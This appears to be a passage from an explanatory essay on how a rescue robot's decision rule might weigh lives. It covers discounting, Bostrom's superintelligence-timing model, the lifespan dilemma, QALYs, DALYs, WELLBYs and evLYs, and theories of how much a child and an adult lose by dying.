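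Some arguments for discounting are really about uncertainty, such as the possibility that the child may die in a war or an epidemic that no life table predicts. That danger is a reason to lower the chances s₁, s₂, s₃. An agent that also discounts for it counts it twice. Bostrom makes this point when he separates the risk of death from "pure time preference", which is caring less about a benefit simply because it comes later. Uncertainty is also unlikely to justify a rate as high as 5%, since half of all children would die within 14 years if they faced an extra 5% risk of death every year.

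A second argument for discounting future years of life comes from budgeting. A health service that discounts money but not years of life can make almost any programme look better by postponing it, since money invested today will pay for more treatment next year, and the same reasoning will apply again the year after. Discounting both at the same rate removes this incentive to wait. This is a good argument for a health service with savings, but it doesn't apply to a robot outside a burning house, because the robot cannot postpone the rescue.

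That leaves pure time preference. Many people prefer good things sooner, and they may be entitled to plan their own lives that way, but an agent that discounts is comparing one person's years with another's. Suppose both victims survive and live through the year after their 70th birthday, which the adult reaches in 10 years and the child in 64. At a 3% discount rate, the adult's year counts for five times as much as the child's, although the child's may be just as good for him. If welfare is what is good for a person, the date of a year seems irrelevant to how much welfare it contains. A defender could reply that the child is less closely connected in mind to the old man he will become. That claim about people's minds, which "How much a child and an adult lose by dying" takes up, gives no reason to discount both people's years at the same fixed rate.

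### Trading the risk of death for a longer life

Undiscounted years lead to surprising choices when lives become very long. Suppose that a person expects to live L₀ more years and could have a treatment that would raise this to L₁, but with a risk *x* of killing them at once. The treatment yields (1 − x) × L₁ expected years. This is more than L₀ only if

x < 1 − L₀ / L₁

So under this measure, doubling remaining life justifies a risk of up to one half, and multiplying it by ten justifies a risk of up to nine tenths. As L₁ grows, the acceptable risk approaches certainty.

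Bostrom applies this formula to the whole of humanity. His question is when, if ever, people should launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, if it might either kill everyone or bring cures for disease and ageing. Some critics have compared developing it to Russian roulette. He thinks a better comparison is a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, because everyone now alive will die fairly soon anyway. His simplest model makes the following assumptions:

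- Only people who already exist count. He calls this a person-affecting stance.
- Without superintelligence, the average person has 40 years left. This is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth, 73, minus its median age of a little over 30.
- If the launch succeeds, everyone's risk of death stays at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Life expectancy is then 1 / 0.0007, or about 1,400 years.
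- The choice is between launching at once and never launching, and a failed launch kills everyone immediately.

The largest acceptable risk is then 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If success added only 20 years, it would be 33%.

Under the survival measure, the risk an agent would accept depends on when it counts survivors. If it counts them a month after the launch, it would reject almost any risk, unlike an agent that counts years of life, because hardly anyone would die in that month without a launch. But few people now living would be alive in a hundred years without the technology, so an agent that counted survivors then would accept nearly as much risk as one that counted years.

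Bostrom does not conclude that anybody should accept a 97% risk, because waiting may make the launch safer. His later models balance that gain against the deaths that occur in the meantime. These are some of the waiting times in the tables of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, before he allows for better or worse quality of life:

| Risk at the start | Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait, no discounting | Best wait, 3% discounting |
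|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 0.1% | None | 142 years |
| 50% | None | None | Never launch |

The last two rows show how much the largest acceptable risk depends on the weight given to distant years. At constant death rates, a remaining life is worth 1 / (r + m), where *r* is the yearly discount rate and *m* is the yearly risk of death. With *r* at 3%, present lives are worth 18.2 and the longer ones 32.6, and the largest acceptable risk falls from 97% without discounting to about 44%.

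Discounting also widens the gap between the risks that the young and the old would accept. Without it, the adult in the two-victim case would accept a 98% risk for the 1,400 years, and the child would accept 95%. At a 3% discount rate, the adult would still accept 47% but the child only 9%, because the child's remaining 74 years already provide most of the discounted value that any life could have. Bostrom similarly finds that the best launch date is earlier for the old and the sick than for the young and healthy.

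The mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as a case for speeding up AI development, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom, however, says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he lists many ways a badly designed pause could backfire. The result depends heavily on the assumption that only existing people count. If future generations count too, human extinction would mean losing far more than the remaining years of everyone alive, and Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays could be worthwhile in that case.

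Readers who accept the person-affecting stance can still object to adding up years across people. Suppose 100 people have 40 years left each, or 4,000 years in all. If 97 of them died today and the other three lived for 1,400 more years each, the total would be 4,200. An agent that maximises expected years would consider this an improvement, and would be just as willing to make the exchange if it had to choose the 97 victims itself. Many people who would consider a gamble in which everyone shares the risk would be horrified by this exchange. They object to how the gains and losses are distributed, so no change to the length of the lives would satisfy them.

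A small chance of very long lives also heavily affects the result. Suppose a launch that kills nobody has only a 10% chance of leading to 1,400-year lives, and that otherwise people keep the 40 years they have. The average after such a launch is 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 years, so launching still raises expected remaining life even with a 77% risk of killing everyone. A designer would have to put the chance of 1,400-year lives far below 10% before the agent became cautious.

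### The lifespan dilemma

A thought experiment devised by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, from an argument by Wei Dai, takes the same reasoning to its limit. In the version that steven0461 and Yudkowsky, in *Lifespan Dilemma*, summarise, an agent can have either a good chance of an extremely long life or a minute chance of an unimaginably longer one. Most people would take the first. The dilemma leads them to the second by small steps:

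1. A person has an 80% chance of living for 10^(10^10) years, a number with ten billion zeros, and a 20% chance of dying within the hour.
2. Somebody offers to multiply the chance of survival by 0.999999, which lowers it to 79.99992%. In return, the new lifespan will be 10 raised to the power of the old one.
3. The offer looks excellent. The person gives up less than one chance in a million and gains a life so much longer that the old one is a negligible fraction of it. By the formula above, the acceptable risk is almost 100%.
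4. The same offer comes again, on the same terms, and the same reasoning recommends accepting it.
5. After a million acceptances, the chance of survival is about 29%. After about 2.3 billion, it is 1 in 10^1000, and the person will almost certainly be dead within the hour.

An agent that maximises expected years accepts every offer and regards the final position as by far the best. Anyone who prefers the first position to the last must refuse one of the offers or have circular preferences. Someone with circular preferences would pay a little to return to the 80% chance and then accept the same offers again. But no particular offer looks like the one to refuse. The dilemma resembles the St Petersburg paradox, in which a gamble has an infinite expected payoff but will almost certainly pay very little, except that the dilemma needs only a finite number of steps.

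### Ways out, and what they cost

steven0461 and Yudkowsky think that rejecting the conclusion requires either a limit on how valuable a life can be or giving up the maximisation of expected utility.

Letting each extra year count for a little less than the one before isn't enough to avoid the dilemma. Bostrom does this in some of his models with a standard formula from economics, which raises the number of years to a power below 1, and he takes a value from health economics that makes the power 0.74. Like most people, an agent using this formula would refuse an even chance of doubling its remaining life or dying, because the largest risk it accepts for a doubling is 40%. But it would still accept a 93% risk to get 1,400 years instead of 40. And because the formula has no upper limit, a large enough increase in lifespan always makes up for a small loss of probability. Even a logarithm, which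 grows far more slowly, doesn't stop the dilemma, since every accepted offer raises the logarithm of the lifespan enormously.

So the value of a life needs a ceiling. One formula with a ceiling of *K* is K × (1 − e^(−L/K)), where *L* is the number of years left. If *K* is 100, then 40 years are worth 33, 1,400 years are worth almost exactly 100, and the acceptable risk in Bostrom's first model drops to 67%. The agent refuses the first offer in the lifespan dilemma because its life is already worth almost 100, and more years would add almost nothing.

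This ceiling has the same form as discounting at 1% a year, so discounting also resolves the dilemma. But the two have different justifications, and the justification affects who gets help. If later years count for less because a life can hold only so much value, the years a person has already lived should count toward that limit. Applied only to the years ahead, the formula values the child's 74 years at 2.5 times the adult's 24. Applied to whole lives, it values the child's survival at 4.2 times the adult's, because the adult's next 24 years come on top of 60 and the child's 74 on top of 6. Past years would cancel out of this comparison if every year counted equally.

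A ceiling makes the agent extremely cautious near the top. An agent with *K* at 100 would refuse to extend a life from 1,000 years to 10,000 if doing so carried a 1 in 20,000 risk of death. People take larger risks for much smaller benefits. It is also hard to justify setting the ceiling at any particular level. Bostrom considers the view that a life is complete at about seventy and gains little from further years. He suspects that this view confuses being old with being ill, lonely and in pain, and that extra years would stay valuable to people who stayed healthy. Even people well past seventy seem to want more life. In a study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients over 80 would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

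Alternatively, the agent could keep an unlimited value for years and treat very small probabilities as zero. The agent would then no longer maximise expected utility, and the approach works less well than one might hope. If the agent ignores any chance below one in a million, it will keep accepting offers until its chance of survival has fallen to about one in a million, which takes some 14 million steps. If it instead ignores small *changes* in probability, it will disregard the added risk of every offer, since each one lowers its chance of survival by less than a millionth.

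Ignoring small chances also makes the agent's choices depend on how someone divides up the possibilities. In the American life table, a boy of 6 has a 0.000137 chance of dying within a year, or about 1 in 2.7 million on an average day. An agent that worked day by day and ignored chances below one in a million would conclude that he could not die that year. The same agent would see no harm in exposing each of ten million people to a one in two million risk of death, though it should expect five of them to die.

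The survival measure also has this problem. If each offer multiplies the number of people saved by ten instead of lengthening a life, the expected number of survivors rises at every step while the chance of saving anybody shrinks towards zero. Capping the value of each life does not help, because the number of lives has no cap. Only a cap on the total value would help, and an agent with such a cap would care less about saving a person when many others were already safe.

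None of this comes up for a rescue robot that takes expected remaining years from an ordinary life table, since the American one stops at 119. But such a table assigns zero probability to large advances in medicine, which a designer may find hard to defend for a child of 6. Suppose there is a 5% chance that in 30 years a therapy will give everyone then alive another 1,400 years. The adult will have died by then, and the child will be 36. The child's expected years after a rescue rise from 74 to about 142, nearly six times the adult's 24. In the variant of the two-victim case with a tipping ratio of 3.5, including the therapy would make an agent that counts years rescue the child instead of the adult. With a ceiling of 100 on the value of the years ahead, the ratio would be about 2.6 even with the therapy included, and the agent would rescue the adult.

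## Adjusting years for how good they are

An agent that counts expected remaining years gives a year in constant pain the same value as a year in good health. To correct this, its designer needs an account of what makes one year better than another, and philosophers have three main ones. Hedonists, such as Bentham and Mill, think only pleasure and pain count. Preference theorists think a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want, whether or not it feels good. Objective list theorists think certain things, such as friendship, knowledge, achievement and health, are good even for people who neither want nor enjoy them.

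Suppose the adult in the two-victim case is a concert pianist who loses the use of a hand in the fire. Two years later she is as cheerful as before. She sees more of her friends and has learned Italian, but she still wants most of all to perform. A hedonist might score that year at 0.9 out of 1, the same as a year before the fire. A preference theorist might give it 0.5, because her strongest wish is frustrated. A list theorist would weigh her friendships and her Italian against her lost career and injured hand, and might give it 0.7. If her remaining 24 years all went the same way, they would count as 21.6, 12 or 16.8 good years depending on the theory, even though all three theorists agree on the facts of her life. These scores are invented, but any designer who weights years by quality has to choose numbers like them.

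Health economists and survey researchers have built several working measures of welfare, although philosophers still disagree about what welfare is. None of these measures exactly matches any of the three accounts.

### QALYs

The QALY, which Harris objected to, multiplies each year of life by a health weight, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. Researchers often get the weights from a time trade-off, in which they describe a condition and ask people how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with it. If a person answers eight, the weight is 8/10, or 0.8.

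Another method, the standard gamble, asks people to choose between living with the condition for certain and a treatment that either restores full health or kills them. If someone finds the two options equally good when the treatment has a 90% chance of success, the weight is 0.9. The standard gamble and the time trade-off tend to give different weights for the same condition. One proposed explanation is that people dislike gambling with their lives, which affects their answers to the first but not the second (Turner, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*).

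Both methods are slow, so most studies give patients a standard questionnaire on topics such as pain and mobility. A formula based on the preferences of a sample of the general public then converts the answers into a weight.

The standard QALY also assumes that people would give up the same proportion of their remaining life for better health however long they have left. Someone who would give up two years out of ten should therefore give up 14.8 out of 74. An agent relies on this assumption if it takes a weight from a question about ten years of life and applies it to the child's 74 years.

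Even people without a particular disease are rarely in perfect health all their lives, and accounting for this can change comparisons between groups. Turner and colleagues cite a study of England in which life expectancy at birth was 79.67 years for men and 83.33 for women. Weighting each year by average health at that age reduced these figures to 68.21 and 68.24. An agent that used a life table to count years of life might therefore prefer saving women, but among newborns this preference would largely disappear if it counted QALYs.

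QALYs leave out everything that makes a life good or bad apart from health. Most economists who use them accept this because they treat health itself as the goal of a health service. Turner and colleagues add that the questionnaires can miss the effects of conditions such as dementia, and that children's quality of life is hard to assess. An agent that may have to rescue a child would rely on some of the weakest data.

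### DALYs

A disability-adjusted life year (DALY) is a year of healthy life lost, so fewer is better. Each death adds the years the person would otherwise have lived. Illness adds the years people spend with a condition, multiplied by a disability weight from 0 (full health) to 1 (as bad as being dead). Ten years with a condition weighted 0.2 add two DALYs.

The Global Burden of Disease study, the main source of DALY estimates, uses one standard life table for everybody. For each age, the table gives the longest remaining life expectancy recorded in any country, so a child's death counts as much in a poor country as in a rich one. A designer would want a standard table to have the same effect in a rescue agent.

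The study's disability weights now come from surveys in which respondents read descriptions of two people and judge which is healthier. These weights reflect health more narrowly than QALY weights do. Critics complain that blindness gets a low weight, because a blind person may be perfectly healthy and still find many things much harder. Because disability weights are narrower, subtracting one of them from 1 does not reliably give the QALY weight for the same condition.

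Early DALYs also had age weights, which gave less value to years lived in childhood and old age. The usual formula multiplied a year at age *x* by 0.1658 × x × e^(−0.04x). The weight peaked at about 1.5 at age 25 and fell to about 0.5 by age 80. In the two-victim case, these weights would make the child's remaining years worth about 83 and the adult's about 16. The ratio would rise from 3.1 to 5.1, because the child has all his most heavily weighted years ahead of him.

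Defenders of the age weights argued that young adults support both children and the old. Critics thought it unfair to value people's years by how useful they were to others. The study dropped the weights in its 2010 edition, which also narrowed the DALY to a measure of lost health. Age weights based on social role don't belong in a measure of health or of welfare. If a parent's survival benefits her children, a utilitarian agent should count that benefit as part of the children's welfare.

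### WELLBYs

The WELLBY adjusts years for life satisfaction rather than only for health. In surveys, people rate how satisfied they are with their lives on a scale from 0 to 10, and one WELLBY is one point on that scale for one person for one year. Someone who lives for 24 years at a satisfaction of 7 has 168 WELLBYs.

A health measure can miss much of what people think makes a life satisfying. In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) described five imaginary people to a British sample and asked how satisfied each would be. Three of the five were in good health and differed in their work, their relationships and how much sport they played. All three could have a QALY weight of 1, but participants gave them median satisfaction scores of 10, 8 and 6.

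People rate their own satisfaction, and their scores depend on what they expect. Somebody who has learned to expect little may report a 7 in circumstances that another person would find miserable. People may also misreport their satisfaction if they know that it will influence policy. Small children cannot answer the question, so an agent would have to guess their scores. The section "Comparing one person's welfare with another's" covers the separate problem of whether a 7 means the same for two adults.

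### A child who would survive with a disability

Suppose the child in the two-victim case would survive with a lasting disability and a quality weight of *q*, and the adult would survive in full health. The child then gains 74*q* QALYs and the adult gains 24. With a tipping ratio of 1.4, the agent goes to the child first only if 74*q* is more than 33.6, so *q* must be above about 0.45.

| Child's quality weight | QALYs if the adult goes first | QALYs if the child goes first | Choice |
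|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 29.0 | 49.2 | Child first |
| 0.8 | 27.5 | 40.3 | Child first |
| 0.5 | 25.3 | 27.0 | Child first |
| 0.4 | 24.6 | 22.6 | Adult first |

The calculation is the same whether the fire caused the disability or the child was born with it. If two 6-year-old boys had the same chance of survival and the same life expectancy, but one was disabled, the agent would go to the other first. Many disabled people and their advocates object that such an agent treats disabled people's lives as worth less than other people's.

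Harris called this double jeopardy. A misfortune first leaves a person with a poor quality of life, and then decision-makers who use QALYs deny her life-saving treatment because of it.

Chappell again separates the benefit of a treatment from the worth of the person, and replies that QALYs measure the benefit. The benefit depends only on the person's prospects with and without treatment, so a poor starting point can even be an advantage. An operation that raised a boy's quality weight from 0.4 to 1 for 74 years would provide 44.4 QALYs, nearly twice as many as saving the healthy adult. Chappell also points out that most people think it worthwhile to prevent disabilities, which would be hard to explain if years with a disability were always just as good.

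This reply works only if the weights are accurate, and Chappell leaves open whether those in use exaggerate the harm of some disabilities. There is reason to think they do. Turner and colleagues cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's observation that people who become paraplegic suffer badly at first but often adapt, which outsiders tend not to expect. Suppose the public gives the child's condition a weight of 0.4 and people who live with it give it 0.7. An agent using the public's weight would go to the adult first because outsiders had underestimated how good the child's life is.

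Some weights are negative because the public considers certain conditions worse than being dead. Schneider (2021), in *The QALY is ableist*, objects that extending the lives of people with these conditions then counts as a loss, even though they usually think their lives well worth living. If the child's condition had a negative weight, the agent would leave him in the fire even if there were no adult to save. If he would have been glad to live, the measure has failed to track what benefits him.

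The designer could use patients' own weights instead, but this would also make cures look less valuable, because raising someone from 0.7 to 1 provides half as many QALYs as raising them from 0.4 to 1. A patient who has adapted well would get higher priority for rescue but lower priority for treatment.

Even if the weights were perfect, some people would find it unfair for bad luck with health to lower a child's chance of rescue. That complaint is about how to distribute benefits, and Chappell accepts that a decision-maker may give extra weight to people who are worse off.

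### What the evLY repairs, and its price

The equal value of life years measure (evLY) keeps quality weights for some purposes and drops them for others. It comes from the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), an American non-profit that assesses whether drugs are worth their price. Tufts CEVR's *From QALYs to Equal Value Life Years* explains that ICER introduced the evLY in response to legal restrictions on QALYs and has reported it alongside QALYs since September 2019.

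As ICER (2024) describes it, the evLY uses the same quality value for every year that a treatment adds to a patient's life, regardless of age, disability or severe illness. Improvements in the years that the patient would have lived anyway still count, as they do in QALYs. If each added year counts as 1, then

evLYs gained = years added + (years lived anyway × improvement in quality)

ICER in fact weights each added year at about 0.85, the average health of Americans, but a uniform weight cancels out when the agent compares two rescues. If both victims would die without help, every year after the rescue is an added year. The child's survival then counts for 74 years and the adult's for 24, whatever the child's disability, so the agent goes to the child first.

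This answers the objection about disability but not the one about age. ICER's *Cost-Effectiveness, the QALY, and the evLY* says that the measure carries no risk of discrimination against any patient group. An old person might disagree, since she has fewer years to gain. The US Inflation Reduction Act forbids the government, when it negotiates drug prices, to treat extending the lives of elderly, disabled or terminally ill people as less valuable. Harris would not accept the evLY either, because it still counts years. A disability that shortens life also still lowers a person's score.

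The evLY achieves equal treatment by ignoring how good the added years are, and this can harm the people it is meant to protect. In the earlier rescue example, rescuers can free an adult quickly, with a 0.90 chance of survival and the loss of both legs, or slowly, with a 0.89 chance and no injury. The fast way scores 0.90 × 24 = 21.6 evLYs and the slow way 21.4, so an agent that counts evLYs chooses the fast way, and she loses her legs for one extra percentage point in her chance of survival. She would almost certainly prefer the slow way, and nobody else is affected. *A principled approach to non-discrimination in cost-effectiveness* (Lakdawalla and Doctor, 2024) cites a proof that any ranking based on equal value for life extension can conflict with the Pareto principle, which requires choosing an option that everybody prefers.

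Lakdawalla and Doctor also show that evLYs can give inconsistent comparisons. Suppose a patient will die without treatment, drug X would give her ten years at a quality of 0.5, and drug Y would give her ten years at 0.9. Compared with no treatment, each drug provides ten evLYs, so they rank equally. But compared directly with X, drug Y adds no years and raises the quality of ten years by 0.4 each, so it is better by four evLYs. Lakdawalla and Doctor favour a rival measure, which they admit does not prevent discrimination in every case, but readers can check the inconsistency for themselves.

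This inconsistency matters for an agent because the utilitarian decision rule requires a number for each outcome, but the evLY measures only changes from one outcome to another. The designer would have to choose a fixed starting point, such as what would happen if the agent did nothing, and that choice could affect who gets help.

### The neutral point

The neutral point is the level of welfare at which another year of life is neither good nor bad for the person. On the QALY scale it is 0 by definition. On the life-satisfaction scale somebody has to decide where it is, because a person who answers 0 is saying that they are not at all satisfied, which doesn't mean they would be as well off dead.

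If the neutral point is *n*, saving someone who would live for *L* years at a satisfaction of *s* is worth L × (s − n). Raising *n* lowers the value of saving lives, but it does not affect the value of improving them, since going from 6 to 7 is a gain of one point wherever the neutral point is. Suppose the adult would live her 24 years at 7:

| Neutral point | WELLBYs from saving her | People who would have to gain one point for 24 years to match this |
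|---|---|---|
| 0 | 168 | 7 |
| 2 | 120 | 5 |
| 5 | 48 | 2 |

A government that moved the neutral point from 0 to 5 might therefore shift money from ambulances to mental health care without learning anything new about either.

Moving the neutral point can also change whom a rescuer saves first. In the two-victim case, it makes no difference if both people would have the same satisfaction. But suppose the adult's satisfaction would be 8 and the child's, after his injuries, would be 5. With the neutral point at 0, the child's survival is worth 370 WELLBYs and the adult's 192, a ratio of 1.9, so the agent goes to the child first. With the neutral point at 3, the figures are 148 and 120, a ratio of 1.2, and the agent goes to the adult first. The choice changes when the neutral point is at about 2.5.

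There is little evidence on where the neutral point is. Cooper and colleagues report that participants in a 2018 study placed death at about 2 out of 10, but their own participants seemed to place it lower. They were offered a gamble in which a person living at about 2 would either rise to about 4 or die. Two-thirds refused even odds when choosing for themselves, though they would have had nothing to lose by accepting if they thought life at 2 was no better than death. A neutral point of 5 looks too high for another reason. About 6% of people in Britain report a satisfaction below 5, and an agent with this neutral point would count saving any of them as a loss.

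### Trading years of life against years in poverty

A time trade-off can also value things other than health. In *For Shorter or Poorer*, a Melbourne Institute working paper, Decerf, Sterck and Hoy (2026) used one to measure how bad people think it is to be poor. They surveyed nearly 20,000 people in Colombia, India, Indonesia, Nigeria, South Africa, Britain and the United States.

Each respondent imagined having a painless disease that would kill them in 4, 10 or 20 years. A drug would give them between 1 and 40 more years, but it was so expensive that they would spend the rest of their life below their country's poverty line. Let θ be the share of a year's welfare that a person loses by being poor. Someone with *D* years left who could gain *N* more should take the drug if (D + N) × (1 − θ) is greater than *D*, which means that

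θ < N / (D + N)

A person who refuses to trade ten ordinary years for twenty in poverty therefore has a θ of at least 0.5. By varying *D* and *N*, the researchers could estimate how θ was distributed across the population.

Without discounting, the median was 0.95 and the mean 0.71. Country medians ranged from 0.64 in Nigeria to 0.97 in Colombia. Decerf and colleagues recommend 0.75 as a benchmark, which makes losing one year of life as bad as spending 1.33 years in poverty. They recommend 0.5 as a cautious minimum, which makes it as bad as spending two years in poverty. Showing people photographs of poor homes hardly changed the estimates. In a separate question, 67% thought their compatriots would rather die at 50 having never been poor than live in poverty until 75.

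The results look less reliable as a measure of how poverty affects a person's own welfare. Most respondents were not poor, so the survey has the same weakness as health weights from people who have never had the condition. The drug would also impoverish the respondent's whole household. In a related question, where the drug would halve household income, one of the most common reasons people gave for refusing was the effect on their family. A utilitarian agent already counts the family's welfare separately, so using these estimates would count some of the harm twice.

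The neutral point also affects θ, which is the gap between an ordinary life and a poor one divided by the gap between an ordinary life and the neutral point. If an ordinary life scores 7 and a poor one 4, θ is 0.43 when the neutral point is 0 and 0.75 when it is 3. Decerf and colleagues cap θ at 1 because they hold that no policy should treat a poor person's death as an improvement.

The researchers intend the figure for decisions such as whether to cut energy subsidies, where cleaner air saves lives but higher prices make people poorer. An agent that used it to decide which victim to rescue first would produce the double jeopardy Harris described. If θ is 0.75, a year in poverty has a weight of 0.25. For a child who would be poor all his life, that is well below the threshold of 0.45, so the agent goes first to an adult who is not poor. If θ is 0.5, the weight rises to 0.5, which is above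 the threshold, and the agent goes first to the child. The range of estimates the researchers consider plausible is too wide to settle the choice, and many people would say a rescuer should not use the figure at all.

### Whether every point of satisfaction is worth the same

Adding up WELLBYs assumes that raising someone's satisfaction score from 2 to 4 is worth as much as raising it from 8 to 10. Cooper and colleagues tested this assumption on 300 people, matched to the British population by age, sex and party. The participants chose between outcomes for the five imaginary people, whose median satisfaction scores were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2.

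In the personal questions, participants could keep one of these lives for certain or accept a treatment that might lead to a better life or a worse one. The first offer had a 1 in 2 chance of the worse outcome. Each time they refused, the chance fell, first to 1 in 5, then 1 in 10, and eventually 1 in a million. In the social questions, they chose as policymakers between giving everyone the same life and adopting a policy that would benefit some people and harm others, without knowing which group they would be in.

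When choosing for themselves, typical participants refused even odds but accepted a 1 in 5 chance of the worse outcome. Cooper and colleagues infer that losing one step mattered about 2.2 times as much to these participants as gaining one. The typical ratio was about 6 when participants chose for society. When gambles involving death were excluded, 79% of participants were averse to personal risk and 87% to inequality, and neither attitude was related to their politics.

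If each two-point step down the scale matters 2.2 times as much as the one above it, going from 2 to 4 is worth about ten times as much as going from 8 to 10. A sum of WELLBYs counts both improvements as two points. The tenfold estimate is rough because it links median answers to separate questions. Cooper and colleagues also calculated the level of satisfaction that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual British distribution. The average score was 7.45. Participants' personal choices implied an equivalent of 6.8 to 7.0, and their social choices implied 5.7 to 6.5. The gaps shrink if people overestimate small risks. A typical correction for this puts the equivalent 0.3 to 0.7 points below the average.

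The results suggest that a designer should convert satisfaction scores into welfare with a curve that flattens towards the top before adding them up. This can change whom the agent rescues first. Suppose the adult would live at 8 and the child at 2, with the neutral point at 0. In plain WELLBYs, the adult's survival is worth 192 and the child's 148, so the agent goes to the adult first. On a curve built from the median personal choices, with death at 0 and the best life at 1, a year at 2 is worth about 0.56 and a year at 8 about 0.98. The child's survival is then worth 1.8 times the adult's, so the agent goes to the child first. Most of the curve's rise is between death and a life at 2, so quality of life affects the choice much less than it does in plain WELLBYs.

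This use of the curve assumes that people refuse gambles because the lower outcomes are much worse for them. If they also refuse partly because they dislike risk itself, the curve exaggerates how quickly welfare levels off. The social choices are even less suitable as a measure of welfare. Nearly three-quarters of participants were more averse to inequality than to risk in their own lives. The lives were the same in both sets of questions, so the extra aversion cannot come from how good each life is for the person living it. A designer who wants an agent to share that aversion should put it in the rule for adding up welfare.

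## How much a child and an adult lose by dying

An agent that counts remaining life, whether in plain years, QALYs or WELLBYs, assumes that the harm of death to a person equals the good life it takes from them. Philosophers call this the deprivation account. Thomas Nagel defended it in a 1970 essay, and Millum's *Putting a Number on the Harm of Death* says it is now the dominant view among philosophers. One advantage, Millum notes, is that it treats death like any other harm, by comparing what happens to someone with what would have happened otherwise. It also allows that death may not be bad for someone whose remaining life would have been mostly suffering.

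Suppose everybody who escapes an early death lives to 80, at the same level of welfare throughout. Someone who dies at age *a* then loses 80 − *a* good years, so the younger of two victims always loses more, and a newborn loses the most. The two-victim case differs slightly, because the child would live to 80 and the adult to 84. The child still loses far more, 74 years against the adult's 24. If a newborn with 80 years ahead took the child's place, with the same chances of survival, the agent would have an even stronger reason to help the newborn first.

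Followers of Epicurus deny that death is bad for the person who dies, because by then nobody is there to be harmed. They add that nobody experiences being dead, and that nobody considers it a misfortune not to have existed before birth. A defender of the deprivation account can reply that people can lose something without feeling the loss, as when a man's relatives cheat him out of an inheritance he never hears about. Few people fully accept the Epicurean view. An agent that followed it would count the pain of dying and the grief of relatives, but would have no reason, for the victim's own sake, to save anyone from a painless death.

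### The young adult and the newborn

Many people think that dying is worse for a 25-year-old than for a newborn. According to *Health Care Rationing and the Badness of Death* (Campbell, 2019), the philosopher Jeff McMahan thinks this typically holds even if the newborn would have had twice as many good years. The 25-year-old has plans, attachments and some idea of the life she expects to lead, while the newborn is barely sentient and doesn't know that it has a future.

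This intuition may come from thinking about the friends who would grieve for the young woman, rather than about what the victims themselves lose. A utilitarian agent already counts that grief as part of the friends' own welfare, so the intuition matters for the welfare measure only if people still have it after they set the grief aside.

Plant, McGuire and Dupret point out in *The elephant in the bednet* that the deprivation account needs a moment at which death starts to be bad. If that moment is birth, dying the day before is not bad for the victim at all, while dying the day after is worse than dying at any other age. Choosing an earlier or later moment only moves this jump. People who find the jump implausible have a reason to prefer a gradualist view, on which death gradually becomes worse for a child as the child's mind develops.

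### McMahan's time-relative interest account

McMahan's version of gradualism builds on the work of Derek Parfit, who argued that what matters in survival is psychological connection to a future self, not the continued existence of the same body. McMahan thinks this connection is stronger the more of a person's mental life lasts from one time to another, the richer that mental life is, and the more the earlier and later mental states refer to each other. A woman who plans a journey, makes it and remembers planning it has many such links, while a newborn has almost none to the adult it will become.

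On this account, a person's interest in a future good depends on the size of the good and on how strongly they are now connected to the self who would enjoy it. McMahan calls this a time-relative interest, because it can be weak at one age and strong at another. Death is bad for someone to the extent that it frustrates such interests. If *c* is the strength of connection, from 0 to 1, then

loss = c × years lost × welfare per year

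Strictly, each lost year should have its own *c*, because a boy of 6 is closely connected to himself at 7 and much less to himself at 70. The single *c* in the formula is an average over all the years he would lose.

As a child grows, *c* rises and the number of years at stake falls. Death gets worse with age as long as *c* grows by a larger percentage than the remaining years shrink. A 6-year-old boy with 74 years left uses up about 1.4% of them by his next birthday, so if his connection to his future grows by even 2% that year, dying at 7 would be worse for him than dying at 6. Because even slow psychological growth can outweigh the loss of a year, anyone who thinks this growth continues through the teens will put the worst age to die in adolescence or early adulthood, as McMahan does.

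Plant and colleagues illustrate the account with a straight line. Connection begins six months after conception and rises steadily until it is complete at 5, 15 or 25. With a line like this, the worst age to die is the age at which connection becomes complete. These are the losses for the two victims, and for a newborn in the child's place, in fully counted years:

| Account | Newborn | Child of 6 | Adult of 60 | Newborn or adult first? | Child or adult first? |
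|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deprivation | 80 | 74 | 24 | Newborn | Child |
| Connection complete at 5 | 3.8 | 74 | 24 | Adult | Child |
| Connection complete at 15 | 1.3 | 30.3 | 24 | Adult | Adult |
| Connection complete at 25 | 0.8 | 18.3 | 24 | Adult | Adult |

The child's *c* multiplies his 74 years just as a quality weight would, so the threshold is the same as in the disability example: the agent goes to him first only if *c* is above about 0.45. If *c* rises in a straight line with age and connection is complete at 15, the child loses 1.26 times as much as the adult, which is below the tipping ratio of 1.4. The agent goes to him first if connection is complete before the age of about 13 and a half. The threshold for a newborn is slightly lower, at 0.42, because the newborn has more years to lose, but none of the straight lines puts a newborn's *c* above 0.05.

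### Choosing the curve

McMahan's theory doesn't determine which of these lines is right. Millum tried to work out the ages at which children acquire the mental characteristics that McMahan mentions, and found that the ages depend on how one interprets the characteristics. If self-awareness means recognising oneself in a mirror, children have it at about 18 months. If it means feeling embarrassed, they have it by 2, and if it means understanding that one exists over time, they have it at 3 or later. McMahan also doesn't explain how much each characteristic should count. Other theories that support gradualism would give different curves. One is the view that only persons have a claim on scarce resources and that a child becomes a person by degrees.

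Millum proposes a smooth curve that starts at 28 weeks of pregnancy, when a foetus can probably feel pain, comes close to its peak at 18 to 24 months and reaches 1 by the age of 5. He would rather overvalue small children's lives than undervalue them, because he thinks a 2-year-old is much more likely to have everything that makes death bad than to have little or none of it. With this curve, the child in the two-victim case has a *c* of 1, so the agent goes to him first, as it does on the deprivation account. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen has proposed values that don't reach 1 until about age 18.

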